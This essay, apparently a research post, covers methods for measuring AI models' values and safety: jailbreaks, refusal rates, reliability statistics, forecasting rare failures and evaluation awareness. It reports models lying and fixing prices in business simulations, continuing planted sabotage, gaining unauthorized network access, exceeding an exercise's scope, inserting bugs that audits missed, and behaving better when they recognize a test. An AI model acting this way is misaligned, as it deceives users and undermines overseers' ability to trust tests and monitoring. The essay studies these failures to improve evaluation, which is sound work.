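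If a jailbreak corrupted the model's portrayal of its character, it would probably affect more than refusal. So if refusal disappears but the harm signal remains, a conflict between goals is a somewhat better explanation. But people look for jailbreaks that produce usable answers, and they would discard inputs that also ruined the model's knowledge or fluency. The known jailbreaks would therefore have narrow effects even if they exploit faults in the network.

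Checking whether a jailbreak changes the Assistant's other traits would help show how it works. If the jailbreak selects a malicious character, the model should also become less honest about unrelated matters. If it shifts the balance between helping and avoiding harm, honesty should stay about the same. If it corrupts the model's portrayal of the Assistant, other traits should change erratically. Lu and colleagues found that keeping activations within a fixed region along the Assistant Axis made models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which is some evidence that character selection matters in those cases. Other jailbreaks may work differently.

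### How far refusal stands for harmlessness

A high refusal rate can come from a general readiness to decline. Son and colleagues trained one copy of Llama to admit ignorance and then to refuse unsafe requests, and trained another in the opposite order. Both refused every unsafe request in one test set, but the first refused 15% of the harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, and the second refused 75%. The second was therefore much worse at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones.

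A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model has become malicious. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgement of harm. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, the blogger yongzx asks whether models that stop refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning should count as emergently misaligned.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning might have broad effects because it changes a refusal signal that many subjects share. This could explain why a model stops refusing harmful requests on many subjects at once. It can't fully explain emergent misalignment, in which a model might recommend a crime when someone asks how to make quick money. That request is harmless, so the harm comes from the model's choice of answer rather than from a failure to refuse.

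The same is true when a model acts as an agent. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximize profit while running a business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A well-behaved model should agree to run a business, so testers could not predict this behavior from its refusal rate. Refusal rates are reasonable evidence of how a model handles openly harmful requests, provided that testers also count mistaken refusals, but they are poor evidence of the harm a model might do while carrying out a request it was right to accept.

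## What each position implies for testing models

A test covers only a tiny share of the situations a model will meet, so evaluators have to infer how it will behave in the rest. The four positions disagree about when this inference is safe, and therefore about what to measure.

An evaluator who believes in a single trait wants one precise score for the model's level of honesty, t. Given t and the pressure h in an untested situation, the evaluator can use the one-trait formula to predict how the model will behave there. Suppose a model lies in 1% of sales calls, and the pressure in debt collection, estimated from tests of other models, is 3 units higher. If F is the logistic curve, these units are log odds, and the model should lie in about 17% of debt-collection calls. The best questions for estimating t are those the model sometimes fails, because a question it always or never fails barely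 narrows the estimate.

If strategies compete, the evaluator should estimate each strategy's weight in many conditions, using questions on which the strategies disagree. When "tell the truth" and "agree with the user" lead to the same answer, the evaluator can't tell from that answer which strategy produced it.

If models select among characters, evaluators should study both the Assistant and the characters that might replace it. Each conversation should test several traits, including some unrelated to safety. A malicious character may boast much more often than it gets the chance to do serious harm, so boasting could serve as an early warning. Distance from the Assistant isn't enough to identify a malicious character, since Lu and colleagues found that angels and demons were about equally far from it.

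Sceptics would improve the instruments before trying to measure a model's values. They would word questions both for and against a trait, swap the order of the options, allow neutral answers and compare the results with the model's behaviour in free text. They would treat a score as a property of the model and the questionnaire together until different instruments gave similar results.

### Splitting the variation

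All four evaluators could analyse their results with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. For several models, each tested repeatedly in several contexts, the model of a score is

score = overall average + model + context + (model × context) + noise

The model term is how much better or worse one model does across all contexts, and the context term is how much easier or harder one context is for all models. The model × context interaction is whatever is specific to one model in one context. The percentages of honest answers below are invented.

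| | Homework help | Sales call | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| Model B | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| Model C | 95 | 65 | 80 |
| Model D | 75 | 85 | 80 |

Model A is 10 points more honest than B in both contexts, so the model term accounts for all of the difference between them. C and D have the same average and differ only through interaction. On the one-trait view, interaction is an error to average away, but if strategies compete, it is the main thing to explain, because it shows that a change of context shifts the balance between them differently in different models. Some interaction can arise merely because scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves good models little room to differ in easy contexts. Converting the scores to log odds mostly removes this effect, but not a reversal like the one between C and D.

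The theory also gives the reliability of a model's average score:

G = σ²_M / ( σ²_M + σ²_MC / n_C + σ²_E / (n_C · n_R) )

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MC the variance of the interaction and σ²_E the variance of the noise. The test uses n_C contexts with n_R questions in each. G runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in average scores would carry over to a new set of contexts of the same kind. With invented variances of 10, 40 and 200, it comes to:

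| Contexts | Questions per context | Total questions | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.53 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.56 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.71 |

More questions in the same five contexts cannot raise G above 0.56, because they reduce only the noise. Spreading the original 100 questions over 20 contexts raises G much more. Using one question per context would raise it further, but then nobody could separate interaction from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks scored by a language model, and therefore scores each combination three times.

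Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to models' preferences about their own treatment. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, in five question formats, five times each. Excluding noise, 87.6% of the variation specific to a model changed with the format and 12.4% stayed the same. In simulated data where the format made no difference, the same analysis attributed an average of 27.8% to format, so the method alone doesn't explain the result.

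The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.05 with one format and one repetition, and 0.35 in the full experiment. Hung calculates that doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.38, but doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. The new formats would have to differ in substance from the existing ones, because asking models to choose and asking them to predict their choice gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99). Forced-choice rankings, however, had a correlation of −0.29 with those from a format in which a model collects points until a penalty described in words becomes too severe.

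Not every preference depended so heavily on the format. Differences between models in their attitude to human oversight had a reliability of 0.89, but Hung detected no stable differences for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's parameters. The oversight figure may well be lower if the study is repeated, because it is the highest of 15 and comes from only five models. Three others, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

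Safety scores also contain large interactions between the model and the test setup. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. Scaffolds are programs that organize a model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of the model. On the sycophancy benchmark, the models avoided sycophancy in 33.8% of direct answers and in 34.5% of answers across all four conditions (direct testing and the three scaffolds), so scaffolds seemed to make little difference on average. But one scaffold, map-reduce, made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8.

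Those two models are the extremes of the six, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gap. Map-reduce also removed the answer options before most copies of the model saw the question, and sceptics could attribute some of the change to that. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions typically moved scores by 5 to 20 points, though the two formats were also scored differently. The estimated reliability of a single safety score across the four benchmarks was 0.25, but with only six models and four benchmarks, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, too wide to show whether such a score is worthless or very good.

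### One design for all four

A single experiment could give each evaluator the data they need if it varied the conditions on which the positions disagree.

| Condition | Settings | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | short, medium, long | Whether weights shift predictably with more input |
| Deployment context | four writing or agent tasks | Whether models keep the same order everywhere |
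| Cue from the training data | absent, present | Whether a cue brings out one habit or a whole character |
| Training checkpoint | three stages of post-training | Whether training moves all situations the same way |
| Reasoning before answering | on, off | Whether reasoning changes which strategy decides |
| Question format | multiple choice, free text | Whether the score depends on the instrument |

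The table includes reasoning because of an experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then tested it for self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, it was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still appeared to hide some of it.

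Evaluators often save money by starting from a standard set-up and changing one setting at a time. In Kaplan's case, that could have missed the problem, because the failure appeared only when the model had received the harmful training and reasoning was off. Most of that training had no visible effect while reasoning was on.

The table has 288 combinations, so running 50 conversations for each takes 14,400 conversations per model. A smaller plan uses 12 combinations, chosen so that every pair of settings appears at least once, and takes 600 conversations. It would catch failures like the one in Kaplan's model but could miss any that require three particular settings together.

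Each conversation should include several questions about the same value, because the answers help show whether the model holds one strategy throughout. Answers from one conversation carry less information than the same number from separate conversations. If the ten answers in each conversation correlate at 0.5, 500 answers from 50 conversations carry about as much information as 91 independent answers. Kaplan allows for this correlation by treating six wordings of one question as a single unit.

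Comparisons between checkpoints need a way to tell real changes from noise. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then tests models with known amounts of harmful training to find the smallest change the test can detect. When no change appears, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two dimensions had clearly shifted. A report should therefore give results for each condition and each value, as well as the average.

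Developers already do some of this. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it can measure. The same report describes two settings in which an early version did worse than other Claude models. It was much more aggressive when instructed to maximize profit in a business simulation. When testers had it continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

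The worst of many noisy results looks worse than it is. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in each of 50 contexts, and an evaluator asks 20 questions in each. There is a 55% chance that at least one context will show a failure rate of 20% or more. The evaluator should therefore retest the worst contexts with new questions and report the second result. Kaplan took a similar precaution, writing new questions for two dimensions that had stood out in the preliminary run.

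The last step is to test the rival accounts on conditions that the evaluator didn't use to fit them. Suppose a model is honest in 95% of short conversations about essays, 80% of short conversations about video scripts and 80% of long conversations about essays. Nobody has tested long conversations about video scripts. If length and task each add a fixed amount of pressure against a single trait, the model should be honest in 46% of those conversations. If length and task each independently bring out a separate dishonest strategy, it should be honest in about 67%. With 200 conversations, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, small enough to tell the two predictions apart.

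A result near 46% would not prove the one-trait view, because a single dishonest strategy whose weight follows the log-odds formula would produce the same figure. The held-out conditions should be whole settings, such as the longest context or an entire deployment context, because random questions from conditions already in the data would be much too easy to predict.

### Failures confined to rare contexts

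Suppose a strategy is active in 2% of contexts and causes the model to fail 25% of the time there, but the model never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%. The probability of seeing no failures is 0.995ⁿ in n randomly sampled prompts and 0.75ⁿ in n prompts from the rare contexts.

| Test | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from all contexts | 1.5 | 22% |
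| 600 prompts from all contexts | 3 | 5% |
| 11 prompts from the rare contexts | 2.75 | 4% |
| 100 prompts from the rare contexts | 25 | about 1 in 3 trillion |
| Any number of prompts from the other contexts | 0 | 100% |

If a model's failures are concentrated in rare contexts, 11 prompts from those contexts are about as likely to reveal a failure as 600 random prompts. If the model instead had a 0.5% chance of failing in every context, 100 prompts from the rare contexts would show no failure 61% of the time, so testers can also use targeted prompts to distinguish concentrated failures from diffuse ones.

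After 300 prompts without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below about 1%. This limit applies only to the average over the contexts sampled. The model could still fail 50% of the time in contexts that make up 2% of use, and a company that used it only in those contexts would see half its conversations fail.

Real incidents can be just as concentrated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The search found four, all in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. An earlier search of roughly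 141,000 transcripts found only three of the incidents because a set of transcripts of runs with internet access had been overlooked.

The rate was far higher in another exercise, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute had enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The search of 481 million transcripts would also be a poor basis for predicting behavior in such exercises, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of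 internet access.

Searches on that scale are possible only because most of the work takes little compute. Anthropic first scanned all the transcripts for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Running hundreds of millions of new tests would take far more compute, so evaluators also try to forecast failures that their tests haven't yet produced.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

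Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts that come close to causing a failure. They estimate the probability, however small, that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that the largest probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the highest probability of failure on any one prompt is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the trend continues, 10 million prompts should include one that causes a failure 10% of the time. Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power.

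These forecasts assume that the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the test prompts. That assumption fits a single trait under varying pressure well. A strategy that depends on a cue, such as the request for a Python string in *Conditional misalignment*, could depart from the trend, because responses to prompts without the cue may show no sign of the strategy. If even a few test prompts contain the cue, the method has some relevant data to extrapolate from.

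Once a failure has occurred, an evaluator wants many realistic examples of it to see what they have in common. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating them. If p(y) is the probability that the model produces transcript y, and S is the set of transcripts that show the behaviour, the ideal method would draw each transcript in S with probability

p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S)

where p(S) is the overall rate of the behaviour. In the invented case of the rare strategy, all these transcripts would come from the same 2% of contexts, which would quickly expose it. If the failures came from a uniform propensity, they would be spread over all contexts.

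No earlier training method in the comparison beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour occurs and then fine-tunes the model on those examples. If the behaviour occurs in 0.5% of samples, each example takes about 200 attempts, rising to about a million if it occurs once in a million samples. The tests in *PosteriorBench* include behaviours that software can detect by matching text, such as profanity or switching languages. Finding examples of lying would also require a reliable way to recognize a lie.

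### Cues that nobody has thought of

Tests can only include cues that evaluators know about. A developer can look for possible cues in the training data, as Murray and colleagues did, but outside evaluators rarely have that data, and even a developer can't list every combination of features.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes two kinds of misalignment, and the distinction closely matches the dispute over mixtures. A coherently misaligned model acts as one consistent agent with bad aims, while a model with context-dependent misalignment consists of several "conditionally-elicited sub-agents", at least one of which is misaligned. The report considers coherent misalignment easier to detect but more dangerous, partly because a coherently misaligned model could coordinate its actions across contexts. It says that audits provide less evidence about misalignment in narrow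 contexts, and that Anthropic relies more on monitoring how its own staff use the model to detect it.

Anthropic has tested its audits on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors detected the problem in three earlier exercises. In the most recent one, the model inserted bugs into code only after working with the same external memory file across several contexts. The audit missed this behaviour, but monitoring caught it. The trigger was plausible in real use but absent from both the audit and Anthropic's internal use at the time, so introducing a new tool could have activated the behaviour without any change to the model.

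Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the same distinction under slightly different names. It argues that unknown, severe misalignment across a broad range of inputs is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. It also acknowledges that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, because the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

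### When a model recognizes a test

Some models may behave better when they recognize a test, in which case more prompts from the same test won't show how they behave otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.7, but this doesn't show that the models act on the information. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one experiment that found a difference of more than 1% in compliance in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

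Newer models may use this information more often. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, with access to the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the review linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the model's system card, the document describing Anthropic's tests of it, gives little information about how large the effect of this awareness is or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

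We can't tell from the 43% figure alone how much the audits miss. Suppose they find harmful behaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it is equally likely to recognize a test whether or not the scenario offers a chance to do harm, the rate without recognition would be 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.8%, which is a modest correction. But scenarios that offer a chance to do serious harm may look especially contrived. If the model recognized all of those and only those, the audits would find no serious harm, even if the model would always cause it in real life.

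Researchers can study how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the audit. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The method may not remove all awareness of the test, and Anthropic did not apply it to the most realistic audits. Records of real use avoid this problem but contain fewer extreme situations. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but studied only two small models.

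METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring is a serious problem if it is meant to catch the context-dependent misalignment that audits miss.

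The review was relatively light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but requested only minor changes. Jurkovic and colleagues' main reason for reassurance is that the models' capabilities are limited. This reason holds whichever of the four positions is correct, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan can't do so under any strategy or persona. It will weaken as the models' capabilities improve.
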